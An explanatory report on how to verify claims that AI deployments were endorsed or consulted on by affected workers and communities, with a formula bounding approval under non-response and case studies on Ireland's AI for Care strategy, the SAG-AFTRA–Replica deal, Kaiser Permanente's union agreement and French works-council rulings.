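# Verifying claims that an AI deployment was endorsed by the people it affects

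## What a claim of endorsement says, and what would make it true

An endorsement claim is an attempt to justify a deployment by saying that the people it affects approved of it. Deployment here means using an AI system in a real setting, such as a hospital or a benefits office, or building the data centres that run such systems. Companies make endorsement claims when they announce that staff back a new tool or that a town supports a data centre. Public bodies make them when they present a policy as the joint work of everyone it concerns.

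A regulator, councillor or customer who believes that the people affected by an AI deployment endorsed it has less reason to ask further questions. Outsiders find such a claim hard to check because the organisation making it has often also run the survey, picked the committee or written the minutes. Disputes over these claims involve workers, communities beside mines and data centres, and users of consumer products.

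### Six terms for different things

Announcements often treat several kinds of contact with people as if each were approval. The workplace examples below all concern one imaginary hospital that wants software to listen to appointments and draft the clinical notes.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The organisation tells people what it will do. | The hospital emails nurses that the software starts on Monday. |
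| Consultation | The organisation asks for people's views without giving them power to refuse. | The hospital invites comments on the software, then decides alone. |
| Participation | People take part in shaping the deployment, with more or less influence. | Nurses join the group that tests the software and suggests settings. |
| Acceptance | People go along with the deployment, whatever they think of it. | Nurses use the software because the new rota leaves no time for typing. |
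| Consent | People who know what is planned, and could refuse, agree to it. | A nurse who may keep typing reads what the software records and agrees to use it. |
| Endorsement | People express approval of the deployment itself. | Nurses vote in a secret ballot that the hospital should adopt the software. |

European employment law already separates notice from consultation. The EU's 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees (EUR-Lex, 2015) defines "information" as the employer giving data to employees' representatives so that they can examine a matter, and "consultation" as an exchange of views and dialogue between the representatives and the employer. Neither definition includes a power to refuse.

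Free consent is hard to obtain at work. Mondaq's *Article 29 Data Protection Working Party (WP29) GDPR guidelines on consent* reports that the EU's data-protection regulators consider consent free only if people have real choice and control and can withdraw it. The regulators think it unlikely that employees can refuse an employer's request to process their personal data without fearing the consequences. Their guidelines cover personal data, not AI tools in general, but the same fear can mean that a nurse who says yes to new software is only accepting it rather than endorsing it.

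People can also consent to a tool without endorsing it, or endorse it without having consented. For example, a nurse may permit a tool that she thinks is poor, or like one that she had no power to stop. An endorsement claim meant to justify a deployment needs elements of both consent and endorsement. It is true if the affected people, or someone entitled to answer for them, approved of the deployment that actually took place, knew what it would involve, and were free to say no.

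### Users and affected people

Affected people are everyone whose work, surroundings, data or treatment a deployment changes, whether or not they use the system. In the hospital example, they include the nurses who use the software, the patients whose words it records and the typists whose work it replaces. Even if every nurse surveyed approves, the survey doesn't show whether the patients or typists do.

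AI developers involve users more often than they involve the other people their systems affect. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Of those surveyed, 58% had involved typical end-users. While 32% said their system affected people who do not use it, only 11% had involved such people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. So at most about a third of the respondents who knew they were affecting non-users had involved any, and at most one in seven of those who knew they were affecting the public had involved members of the public. Respondents who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group. The sample came largely from a paid survey platform and does not represent the industry.

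Academic projects that set out to be participatory are similarly selective about whom they include. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 of them and found that they tended to recruit either end users or the workers who label data. The projects' researchers usually chose whom to approach, and often documented the recruitment in too little detail for others to reconstruct it. Some projects deliberately left groups out, such as one that built a tool for healthcare workers and did not recruit patients.

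### Six questions for any claim

1. Who counts as affected? The answer fixes the group whose approval matters, and an organisation can make support look larger by drawing that group narrowly.
2. Who spoke for them? A union, a patients' charity or a panel of managers may each answer on behalf of others, and each needs some authority to do so. In the dispute over the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the voice company Replica Studios, the issue was whether a committee's approval is the workers' approval.
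3. What exactly did the organisers ask them, and when? People who agree to a trial have not agreed to a permanent system. Timing limits the question too. The commonest methods in the survey by Kallina and colleagues were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which come after management has settled what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives together with its intended users or the non-users it would affect.
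4. What did the organisers tell them? Approval of note-taking software means less if the nurses did not know that the hospital planned to cut posts once it worked.
5. Could they refuse, and did anyone pay or press them? Payment does not make a "yes" worthless, but it offers another explanation for it.
6. Does the approval still hold? Software changes after release and people change their minds. Mining companies use the term "social licence" for the continuing informal acceptance of a project by the people around it, as distinct from a legal permit, and they can lose it while the permit stays in force.

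### An example: Ireland's health service

Ireland's first national strategy for AI in healthcare, *AI for Care*, shows how far a public claim of involvement can answer these questions. The Department of Health wrote it with the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the public health service. Work began shortly before April 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann Debate* (2025), and the minister launched the strategy on 11 March 2026. At the launch, Damien McCallion, the HSE's technology chief, called it "Developed with the Department of Health, patients and other stakeholders", as quoted in gov.ie's *Minister for Health publishes Ireland's first national AI for Care Strategy*. The strategy's entry in an international policy database, OECD's *AI for Care* (2026), goes further, describing "extensive stakeholder engagement", a working group of over 30 stakeholders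 and a "participatory approach".

Staff are among the affected people. The government's list of benefits includes software that drafts clinicians' notes and cuts their documentation time by up to 40%, and tools that help radiologists read scans faster.

The weak point is who spoke for those staff. Kevin Callinan, general secretary of the public-service union Fórsa, said in October 2026 that 30 organisations had contributed to the strategy and that none of them represented workers, according to The Irish Times' *Workers as well as employers need to feel AI benefit* (2026). The healthcare unions had complained as soon as the strategy came out that it appeared "without adequate or any real engagement with worker representatives", according to SIPTU's *Healthcare unions express concern about AI policy*. The Irish Times' *Health unions say HSE has 'ploughed ahead' with AI strategy* (2026) reported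 that Edward Mathews of the nurses' and midwives' union said these unions represent the vast majority of the country's healthcare workers.

The official account does not directly contradict this. The OECD entry lists clinicians among those involved but names no union. Although clinicians are workers, a consultant who joins a working group for her expertise has no mandate from the ward staff. In a reply included in RTÉ's *Healthcare unions express concern over AI policy*, the Department of Health acknowledged "concerns about staff engagement" and welcomed the HSE's "dialogue" during the strategy's development, but did not say with whom the HSE had held it.

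An outsider can learn little from the launch announcement about what the organisers asked people or told them. It names kinds of participant but leaves out the questions they answered and the objections they raised. Ireland's health regulator, HIQA, did more for its own guidance on AI in health and social care. It ran public consultations, focus groups and interviews, and published the guidance with a separate report on stakeholder involvement, which a reader can at least use to start checking.

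The announcement mentions no vote and no right of refusal. The unions complained about exclusion, not about payment or pressure. It is also uncertain whether any approval still holds, because the strategy covers five years and the tools are arriving one at a time. HSE's *Launch of AI For Care 2026-2030, first national AI strategy for healthcare* (2026) lists imaging software, a national stroke tool, over 30 innovation projects and the large-scale rollout of Microsoft's Copilot Chat to staff. Approving of the strategy in March does not amount to approving of each of these. On 14 October the Taoiseach, Ireland's prime minister, announced a new forum on AI's effects at work, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about 'displacement' in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). The forum may give workers a say in later decisions, but it does not mean they approved of earlier ones.

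The evidence therefore supports a claim that patients' representatives and various institutions participated, but not that health workers endorsed the strategy. On a close reading, McCallion did not claim that health workers endorsed it. The evidence also does not show that they opposed it. Callinan said that Fórsa was not "in outright opposition to" AI, and Mathews saw both potential benefits and great risks.

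A similar dispute in Northern Ireland shows why the date and content of a meeting matter. The Executive Office stated that it had engaged with union representatives in February while preparing a draft AI strategy for the public sector. The union NIPSA says in its *Member update public sector artificial intelligence (AI) strategy* that it attended one brief introductory meeting on 23 February and heard nothing more before the public consultation opened on 12 August. Both sides agree that they met, but they disagree about whether the meeting counts as engagement. An agenda and minutes would do much to settle that.

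### The arithmetic of missing answers

Many endorsement claims rest on a percentage, such as "nine out of ten staff approve". That percentage usually describes only the people who answered. Simple arithmetic shows how much a reader can infer from it about everyone else.

Suppose that a share r of the affected people answered, and that a share p of those approved. The approvers who are known make up r × p of the whole group. The silent share is 1 − r, and its members might all disapprove or all approve. Approval in the whole group, A, therefore lies between two limits:

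r × p ≤ A ≤ r × p + (1 − r)

If 10% of the people affected responded and 90% of them approved, then at least 9% of everyone affected approves (0.10 × 0.90). At most 99% do, if all the nonrespondents approve too. "Nine out of ten approve" is then compatible with almost any level of approval among the people affected. The gap between these limits is always 1 − r, where r is the response rate, so it narrows only when more people respond, however many of the respondents approve.

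A majority is certain only when r × p, the turnout multiplied by the approval rate among those who answered, exceeds 50%. This is impossible if fewer than half of the people answered, even if all of them approved. With 60% turnout and 90% approval, at least 54% of the people approve, which is a majority, but with 70% turnout and 70% approval the lower limit is only 49%.

These limits are strict because they are calculated without any assumptions about the people who did not answer. A survey can give a much more precise estimate if the organisers choose people at random and nearly all of them reply. If 1,000 randomly chosen people all answer and 90% approve, the estimate for the whole group has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Selection bias spoils most workplace and customer surveys. It arises when the people who answered differ from those who did not answer or were never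 asked. For example, staff who dislike a tool may have stopped opening emails about it. An organisation that wants to claim more than the limits allow has to give a reason to think the people who did not answer resemble those who did.

The choice of group matters as much as the turnout. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 staff, of whom 600 answer a survey about its software and 540 approve. At least 54% of staff approve, so a majority is certain. But the software also records appointments for 4,000 patients, who weren't asked. When they are included, approval among the 5,000 affected people could be anywhere from 10.8% to 98.8%. The formula also counts every "yes" as real approval, so it doesn't correct for a leading question or a manager who watches people fill in the form.

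### Participation washing

Participation washing is the use of apparent public or worker involvement to legitimise a decision that the involvement did not influence. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) describe several forms, in which organisers call something else participation, carry participation out weakly, or use participants' voices to support aims already set. *The Right to AI* (2025) identifies the signs as a lack of real decision-making power and a lack of follow-through. An outsider can look for both by asking what changed because of what people said. High turnout does not show that participants had influence, because organisers can ignore what they say.

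Concern about participation without power predates AI. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, writing about town planning, described a "ladder" of participation with eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She objected that participation without power lets those in charge "claim that all sides were considered" while only some sides benefit. In the 1970s and 1980s, Scandinavian researchers developed workplace participation to give workers more control, including over how employers brought in new technology. Birhane and colleagues recount that large American companies in the same years adopted participatory design chiefly to make better office products at lower cost.

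*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), a study from the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, is based on interviews with nine practitioners at commercial AI labs and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. The practitioners thought well of public participation and could list many methods, but few could describe having used them. They most often mentioned consultation, generally with subject experts instead of members of the public. The researchers concluded that the labs' piecemeal efforts gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the companies.

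One interviewee at a large company recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same person described how the company could treat talking to "some Black people" who "said it's fine" as proof of its own fairness. This is one person's account from a small sample, and many of the interviewees already had an interest in participation, so the labs as a whole may well have done less of it than the interviews suggest. Practice may also have changed since. But two years later, Kallina and colleagues heard a similar account from a developer under pressure to "try and get the answers that we want", and eight of their ten interviewees saw potential conflicts between their organisation's commercial interests and what stakeholders might tell it.

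Groves and colleagues also found that labs had little incentive to publish what they did. Some interviewees worried about how publicity would affect the company's reputation, and one suggested that details of the methods might count as intellectual property. A lab that consulted people well may therefore leave no more public record than one that didn't consult them at all.

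## SAG-AFTRA and Replica Studios: whether a committee's approval is the workers' approval

On 9 January 2024 the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, which represents about 160,000 people, announced a deal with the voice company Replica Studios. The deal set the terms on which Replica could create a "digital voice replica" of a union member, an AI model that speaks new lines in that person's voice, and license it to video game studios. SAG-AFTRA described the deal in its announcement as "Approved by affected members of the union's voiceover performer community", but several well-known members of that community said they had never heard of it.

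### The announcement and the union's reply

Steve Blum, a prolific game voice actor, responded on Twitter: "Nobody in our community approved this that I know of." He said games had long been the bulk of his livelihood and asked whom the union meant, according to Aftermath's *SAG-AFTRA's AI Voice Acting Deal Was A Powder Keg*. Shelby Young, another game actor, wrote that she had just learned of the deal and was "the exact type of member you're talking about". PC Gamer's *Actors' union SAG-AFTRA announces 'ethical AI' agreement with Replica* listed six more actors and directors who objected in public. These objections show that some affected members had not approved the deal. They don't establish how many opposed it, because angry members are more likely to post.

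Some of the anger came from actors who mistakenly thought the announcement meant that the union's talks with the big game companies had ended. Those talks were over a separate contract, the Interactive Media Agreement, and union members had authorised a strike in September 2023, partly over AI. Sarah Elmaleh, a voice actor who chaired the union's bargaining team for games, told Aftermath that the deal covered only Replica and that the Interactive Media Agreement was still unsettled.

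That did not answer voice actor Allegra Clark, who objected that union leaders had approved an AI deal during those talks. "They're not even going to let us vote on our own future?" she wrote. Her worry about the wider contract was reasonable because, as Game Developer reported, the union confirmed that the Replica terms could shape it.

The day after the announcement, the union published the full contract, a summary and answers to common questions, and held a town hall that eased some actors' concerns. According to the answers, the Interactive Media Negotiating Committee, which the union described as "actors who regularly work in the video game industry", had bargained the deal and approved it unanimously. The union's National Executive Committee had then approved it, also unanimously. Members did not vote on the deal, and the union said it never held a membership vote on an agreement with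 a single employer. Performers could decide individually whether to let Replica copy their voices.

### Did the rules require a vote?

SAG-AFTRA's *Constitution* (2021) requires a vote of "the members affected thereby" on national contracts with groups of employers. The Executive Committee may itself approve contracts with single employers. Members also do not have to vote on an agreement if the union's National Board decides it will not apply widely enough to affect a substantial portion of them. Such an agreement needs 60% of the votes cast in the Board or the Executive Committee, a threshold that a unanimous vote meets. Under these rules, the union did not have to ask its members about Replica.

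The union could still have asked its members. The Board can call a referendum on any question, and 10% of members in good standing can force one by petition. The union had also put at least one single-employer deal, with Netflix, to a full vote, according to *Replica Studios AMA with Zeke Alton* (2024), slides for a question session that the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA) held on 15 January. The union was therefore wrong to say "never", if Aftermath reported its position accurately.

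The two committees had different kinds of authority. As NAVA explained, the union's president appointed the 13 members of the negotiating committee for games. They knew the work, but performers had not elected them to the committee. The Executive Committee had a better claim to an elected mandate, because it consists of ten national officers and 14 members of the National Board, which union members elect. But it serves the whole union, including broadcasters and singers, so its members need not have worked in games.

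### Three meanings of "approved"

"Approved by affected members" could mean that the members' representatives approved the deal, that the members themselves approved it, or that each person whose voice Replica copies consents.

The union's account supports the claim that the workers' representatives approved the deal. Two committees with authority under the union's rules voted for it, and nobody in the dispute seems to have denied this. Minutes of the two votes would settle any remaining doubt.

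The members did not approve the deal. They had no ballot, and they could not read the full terms until the deal was public. The union's wording is defensible only if "affected members" means the game actors on the negotiating committee, about 13 people who were both members and affected. Most readers would take the phrase to mean the whole affected group, and the union's usual vocabulary encourages that reading. Its constitution gives "members affected thereby" a vote, and in March 2024 it sent voting instructions for a television animation contract to "All eligible affected members", according to the SAG-AFTRA (2024) ballot booklet. The union could have avoided the problem by announcing that a committee of game performers had negotiated the deal and the Executive Committee had approved it.

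The contract's most detailed provisions concern individual consent, but they set out how performers could agree later and are not evidence that any already had. According to NAVA's slides, Replica must describe the proposed use before a performer agrees, including the game's genre, the size of the role and whether the replica will speak sexual or political lines. Consent for use in a game covers one project at a time, and Replica must ask again if the information changes. Permission to develop a voice model lasts a year. In a dispute, Replica must give the union the information it needs to check whether a game studio complied. A performer who agrees on these terms knows far more about the use than someone who signs a general release.

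This individual consent should not be treated as approval by the workforce, for two reasons. First, actors may consent under pressure. Caroline Kwan, an actor and union member, told Aftermath that most actors "do not have the leverage to say no" to digital copies, because they fear losing the job and later ones too. Second, a replica affects people whose voices it doesn't copy. Aftermath's reporter, Nathan Grayson, pointed out that studios could use replicas for background chatter, the kind of small part in which new actors gain experience. An actor who loses such a part to a colleague's replica is not asked for consent.

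### The 2025 vote on the video game contract

Members did vote on the wider contract, the 2025 Interactive Media Agreement. Graphic Policy's *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve the 2025 Video Game Agreement* (2025) reported that they approved it by 95.04% to 4.96%, after an 11-month strike against several big game companies. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* described an 11-page summary of the terms and several information meetings before the 9 July voting deadline. Members could also have rejected the contract, since the union had only suspended the strike until the result.

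This is much better evidence of members' approval than the Replica announcement offered. But the 95% is a share of the members who voted (AP News, *Video game performers approve contract to officially end nearly yearlong strike*, 2025), so it doesn't measure turnout. By the formula for missing answers, we can be certain that most eligible members approved only if turnout exceeded about 52.6%.

Turnout in the union's votes can fall far below that. In 2026 its members ratified a film and television contract, which also had AI terms, with 91.4% in favour on a turnout of 19.3%, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. So only 17.6% of eligible members are known to have supported it. The result still binds everyone the contract covers, because the union's rules count only the votes cast, and members who didn't vote had the chance to vote no. A ballot can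 therefore give a union full authority to sign a contract even when the result is a poor measure of what its members think.

A ratification vote also combines many questions into one. The video game contract raised pay by 15.17% immediately, with three further raises of 3%, and increased employers' contributions to the retirement fund. A performer might have voted yes for the money, to end the strike, or for the new limits on AI. The union can accurately say that its members ratified the contract, but a game company could not accurately cite the 95% vote as support for voice replicas, because members did not vote on that question separately.

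### Kaiser Permanente: agreeing on a process

In August 2025, Kaiser Permanente, an American non-profit that insures patients and runs hospitals, reached a different kind of AI agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees. The agreement sets up ways for workers to influence future AI projects but does not approve any particular tool.

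*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes the talks from direct observation. Seventeen union representatives and 17 managers held six meetings of two or three days each and spent more than 150 hours on AI and other new technology. The researchers attended the joint sessions and some of the unions' private meetings, but none of management's. They were not complete outsiders, because Kochan had suggested to both sides the special negotiating group and a framework for involving workers, and both sides could comment on the report before publication.

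Under the agreement, a national task force of five union and five management representatives discusses technology that affects at least two of Kaiser's regional markets. Its members can question planned rollouts, bring in experts and make recommendations. Locally, the agreement relies on more than 3,500 existing "unit-based teams", in which staff and managers from the same department meet to improve their work. These teams are to receive training and suggest problems that AI might solve. Kaiser also agreed to upgrade the database of the teams' projects so that it records ideas as well as sponsored projects and lets people elsewhere in the organisation see them.

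Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' contract language, *AI and Technology* (2025), promises employee input in a technology's life cycle, which "may include" everything from identifying the problem to evaluating the result. This is looser than the account in MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal*, a September 2026 article that presented the deal as bringing worker input into every stage of decisions about AI. The task force can make recommendations but cannot block a tool. Kochan and colleagues concluded that the deal's statement of shared values does not set clear, enforceable limits.

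The negotiators argued hardest over when workers should be involved. Union representatives wanted them involved from "inception", when managers first decide what problem a technology should solve. Managers doubted this was practical, and some thought the earliest realistic point was when a rollout was being planned. One warned that promising involvement at inception would invite grievances, because nobody could define when a project began. Union members also asked repeatedly for an inventory of the AI tools already in use, and managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible. Without one, neither the unions nor an outsider can work out how many tools the workers had no say in.

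The deal should still leave better records than the Replica announcement did. Its text is public and includes a late drafting note that moves hiring, performance evaluation and discipline from the clause on ethical use to the list of topics the task force may discuss. If Kaiser later claims that staff shaped a particular tool, a checker could ask for the task force's dated recommendation on it and the dated database entry showing which team raised the problem. The contract also requires Kaiser to inform the union about software that monitors productivity or performance, so there should be a notice for any such tool. Unlike the duty to consult French works councils, which is statutory, these obligations come from a contract. Most of the records would be internal, so an outsider would need Kaiser or a union to release them.

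Kaiser's workers did vote on the package that contained the AI terms. Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026) counted 52 ratified local agreements covering more than 61,000 employees, and Kochan and colleagues report that the AI agreement became an addendum to each. But members voted after two strikes, and the contracts also raised wages by 21.5% over four years, so ratification is weak evidence of what they thought of the AI terms alone. It is no evidence of what members of the Coalition of Kaiser Permanente Unions, a separate group that bargains for other staff, thought of them. Many AI tools will affect both groups, and the negotiators left open how to involve the Coalition.

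### When a committee can answer for its members

There are good reasons to let representatives decide. The Kaiser negotiators heard from clinicians and technology specialists and argued over the meaning of individual phrases, which thousands of people cannot do by ballot. Representatives can also decide faster. According to NAVA's slides, SAG-AFTRA's Executive Committee often approves single-employer deals because there are many of them and the National Board meets only quarterly. The union argued that delay was harmful because foreign and non-union companies were already setting worse terms for AI voices. Workers may also get better terms by bargaining together. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a November 2026 brief published with the technology institute of the American union federation AFL-CIO, argues that workers know best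 what protections they need but that unions enable them to win those protections.

SAG-AFTRA members also elect some of the people who make these decisions, including the president every two years, and 15% of members can force a recall vote. This gives leaders a mandate to make deals that some members dislike. It doesn't show that members agree with each decision, just as a parliament passing a law doesn't prove that most voters support it.

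The difference matters most when members disagree, and SAG-AFTRA knew that they did. GameSpot's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Full Terms Of AI Voice Agreement After Backlash From Members* reported that the union's published answers acknowledged members ranged from "those who would like to ban it to those who are excited" about AI. A unanimous committee vote doesn't show that split. The committee would have reached the same result whether 10% or 60% of game actors wanted a ban. Even a ballot with low turnout records some of the opposition.

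The union's best answer is that the Replica deal let each member choose whether to take the work, with protections, whereas a majority vote would have imposed one side's preference on the other. This is a strong argument for making the deal, but it is weaker for actors who expect replicas to take their parts, because declining the work does not protect them from the competition. The argument also does not justify telling the public that affected members had approved.

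SAG-AFTRA could have found out what members thought without a full postal referendum, because its constitution also allows them to ratify contracts by majority vote at meetings. The union could have published the terms and held its town hall before the announcement, with a vote at the end. Attendance might have been low, but the union could then have reported how many members voted for and against.

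## French works councils: whether staff were consulted before AI tools were deployed

French law requires employers to consult the works council, an elected staff body, before they introduce new technology. "We consulted our staff" therefore has a legal meaning in France, and since 2024 several courts have ruled on what employers must do to consult staff about AI tools. The council does not have to agree, so an employer can consult it, receive a written objection and deploy the tool anyway, as the publisher Infopro Digital did in December 2025.

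### The procedure

Companies with at least 50 employees must consult their works council, or *comité social et économique*, on new technology, as the law firm Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) explains. The Labour Code sets out the main steps, and Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026) quotes it at length.

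1. The employer opens a consultation before it decides. The duty covers new technologies, major changes to working conditions, and any means of monitoring employees' activity.
2. The employer gives the council precise written information. If the council thinks something is missing, it can ask a judge to order the employer to supply it.
3. The council has one month to give its opinion, two if it brings in an expert, and three in some cases involving several councils, according to French Business Law's *Article R2312-6*. The time runs from the date on which the employer provides the information, and a company agreement can set different limits.
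4. The council gives its opinion. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the consultation as complete and the opinion as negative.
5. The employer gives a reasoned reply and explains what it did about the opinion. It does not have to follow it. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that an employer can go ahead after a negative opinion.

Employers and councils dispute the first step most. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025) summarised the case law on it. The employer must consult the council before making a commitment firm enough to affect how the company is organised or run, even if the details are not yet settled. If a project is decided in stages, the employer must consult before each decision. A judge can suspend a project until the employer has consulted the council.

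### Nanterre, February 2025: a pilot that was already a deployment

In January 2024 a company told its works council that it planned to deploy several AI applications. The council asked repeatedly for a consultation, and the company answered that it only had to inform the council. According to *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*, by the law firm CMS, the council sued on 17 June, and management opened a consultation on 26 September. On 19 November the council went back to court, arguing that the company had put the tools into use without waiting for the council's opinion.

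The employer replied that it was still testing the tools. This defence can succeed, because French courts accept that a company may need to try a product before it has a project worth presenting. It failed here because so many people already had the tools. According to Ogletree Deakins, the pilot had run for several months and all the employees concerned were using the tools at least in part. The company had opened Finovox, which detects forged documents, to everyone who reported to the chief operating officer, and had trained the whole communications department to use Synthesia, which generates video.

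On 14 February 2025 the court ruled that this was a "first implementation", not just an experiment. It suspended the tools until the consultation ended, with a penalty of €1,000 a day for each violation, and awarded the council €5,000 in damages.

Maïté Ollivier, a lawyer writing in Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), thinks the number of employees involved strongly influenced the judge. In Ollivier's view, an employer can arguably let some staff try several products in order to choose one before it consults, but it cannot start installing the chosen product and call that a trial. A Paris court had made a similar distinction on 16 January 2024, in a case about a platform on which employees recorded the time they spent on each task. Although the trial was temporary, the company had to consult first because it had already decided to introduce a new system of that kind.

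Anyone checking a claim that a tool was "only a pilot" can look for the same facts in licence counts, training records and log-ins. These records are dated, and they do not depend on whether the employer calls the deployment a pilot.

The Nanterre employer also argued that the council's two-month consultation period had ended with a negative opinion, so there was no consultation left to protect. It was relying on its own council's negative opinion as proof that it had met its duty to consult. The judge rejected this argument because the procedure was still open on the day the council went to court. Counted from 26 September, the two months would have ended a week after that.

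### Which AI tools require consultation

Later cases turned on what counts as new technology and how much it must affect staff.

| Court and date | Tool | Who could use it | Consultation required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Créteil, 15 July 2025 | Generative AI for writing, transcribing and summarising at a trade publisher | Journalists, sales and support staff | Yes |
| Paris, 2 September 2025 | New version of a personnel chatbot at the broadcaster France Télévisions | 1,500 employees | No |
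| Paris, 2 September 2025 | France Télévisions platform giving access to generative AI tools | 800 employees, then all staff | Yes |
| Nanterre, 29 January 2026 | Skills and CV software at the IT company CS Group | All staff, where two business units had used the old software | Yes |
| Paris, 10 February 2026 | Microsoft's Copilot 365 assistant | Volunteers, for four months | No |
| Paris Court of Appeal, 21 May 2026 | ChatGPT and an in-house editorial assistant at a specialist media company | Editorial staff | Yes |

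The Créteil case concerned Gisi and Groupe Moniteur, two subsidiaries of Infopro Digital. Management had told their councils that generative AI was not a new technology and would not affect jobs or the organisation of work, according to a statement by the staff representatives, SNJ's *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*. The court held that AI was plainly new and that its use in the press could affect employees' working conditions. It suspended the tools while the company waited for the councils' opinions, but let the company's working groups on AI continue, as CMS's *L'IA suspendue* reports.

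At France Télévisions, the council had already given an opinion on the first version of the chatbot in June 2022. The new version ran on a large language model, but the judge found no added function that was likely to affect workers. The judge did require consultation on the platform, although the platform's effects on staff were not yet precisely known. CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* criticises this as consultation on a mere suspicion of risk, and points out that 800 people had used the platform for months, long enough for someone to identify its effects. That is a fair point about proof, but a council that has to wait for proven effects can give its opinion only after staff have been affected, and the Labour Code requires the opinion before the decision.

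In the CS Group case, the company argued that its new software continued what the old software did. The court largely agreed, finding that the old product already used AI and that the new functions did not go substantially further. The company lost because of what its managers had said at a council meeting on 17 September 2025. According to the minutes, adoption would be "inevitable" and managers would encourage their teams to use the software. The company would also use the data in annual appraisals, which it had not done with the old product, and in choosing people for assignments. In court, the company said employees remained free not to use the tools. The judge gave more weight to the minutes, ordered a consultation and suspended the rollout.

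Less than two weeks later, the Paris court reached the opposite conclusion about Copilot 365. It gave two reasons, and CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* says either would have been enough. First, the trial was short and voluntary, and the employer had not yet decided to deploy the tool. Second, the council had not shown a real effect on health or working conditions, because the assistant was not tied to particular tasks or jobs and the council's fears about job losses were hypothetical. CMS adds that a council could legitimately ask for consultation if such a trial went on too long and the council risked being presented with a finished decision. The ruling therefore does not exempt every use of Copilot, and a permanent rollout tied to particular jobs could lead to a different result.

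The cases differ mainly in whether the employer had in effect made its decision and whether the tool was likely to change people's work. Whether the software was new mattered less. CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* makes this point by comparing the CS Group software with the France Télévisions chatbot. Both replaced an older tool that did similar things, but CS Group was extending its software to the whole company and linking it to appraisals.

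The legal ground may also have affected the outcome. The Copilot council argued that the tool was a major change to working conditions, whereas the successful councils relied on the rule about new technology. The France Télévisions judge had read that rule as applying to new technology regardless of its importance. CMS doubts that relying on it would have won the Copilot council its case, since the court found no identifiable effect on workers.

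Most of these rulings are interim orders by individual judges, so they do not settle the law. The May 2026 appeal judgment carries more weight, and it favours councils. Flichy Grangé report that the court held that a technology is new if it is new to the company, even if it is common elsewhere. Employees had already been using AI tools on their own initiative, but the court did not accept this as a reason to skip consultation.

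An employer that did not consult its works council has not necessarily broken the law, since it may have been running a real trial or a minor upgrade, but it still cannot say that it consulted.

### What a completed consultation proves

After losing at Créteil, Infopro Digital opened consultations in late September 2025. The two councils hired the same expert firm, which after two months judged management's plan largely incomplete and staff under-informed and untrained. Both councils then gave negative opinions. Management rejected their requests for a charter and for regular further consultation, promised a training plan, and re-enabled the two tools it had disabled in August. This account comes from the staff representatives, in SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025), and management might describe the talks differently. But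 the representatives gave the opinions themselves, so they are a good source for what those opinions were.

Infopro could now truthfully say that it had consulted its staff on generative AI, although the consultation had ended in disapproval. A customer or regulator who took the statement to mean that staff approved would be mistaken.

A completed consultation leaves useful evidence. Comparing the date of the opinion with the date staff first had general access shows whether the employer consulted the council in time. The written information file shows what the council knew. The opinion records objections, which a bare announcement of approval does not. The employer's reasoned reply is the best place to look for the council's influence, because it should record what management changed and what it refused to change. Most of these documents are internal, as at Kaiser Permanente, although a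 court ruling may quote them.

CMS argues that consulting the works council after deployment makes sense only if the employer can still take account of the council's opinion and correct how it uses the tool. If a company has already cancelled its old software and retrained everyone, the opinion may come too late to change anything.

A completed consultation also does not prove that the council expressed a view. Under the statute that sets the time limits, silence counts as a negative opinion, so an employer at least cannot present it as support. But "consulted, negative opinion" can then describe either a council that studied a tool and rejected it or one that ran out of time. Courts can apply such deadlines strictly. In a redundancy case, *Arrêt du 8 juillet 2026* (2026), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held that the works council of the media company Konbini counted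 as consulted once its month had expired, even though the two sides were still in court over the council's wish to appoint an expert.

A favourable opinion would be much better evidence, because it would come from a body that staff elected and that had received written information. It would still be approval by representatives, as in the SAG-AFTRA dispute, and it would not represent the views of customers or job applicants whom the tool also affects. It would also not be consent, because the council had no power to refuse.

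### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act creates a narrower duty across the Union. Under Article 26, before using a high-risk AI system at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives, but does not have to ask for their opinion. According to Recital 92, which Ogletree Deakins quote, the duty is meant to cover workplaces where other laws on information and consultation do not apply, and it leaves existing rights intact. French employers will therefore still have to consult their councils.

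According to the French union federation Solidaires, high-risk systems generally include those that influence recruitment, evaluation, promotion, dismissal or staff monitoring. Not every AI tool used in employment qualifies. Software that feeds into employees' appraisals, as at CS Group, could plausibly qualify, but a tool that tidies up journalists' sentences probably doesn't.

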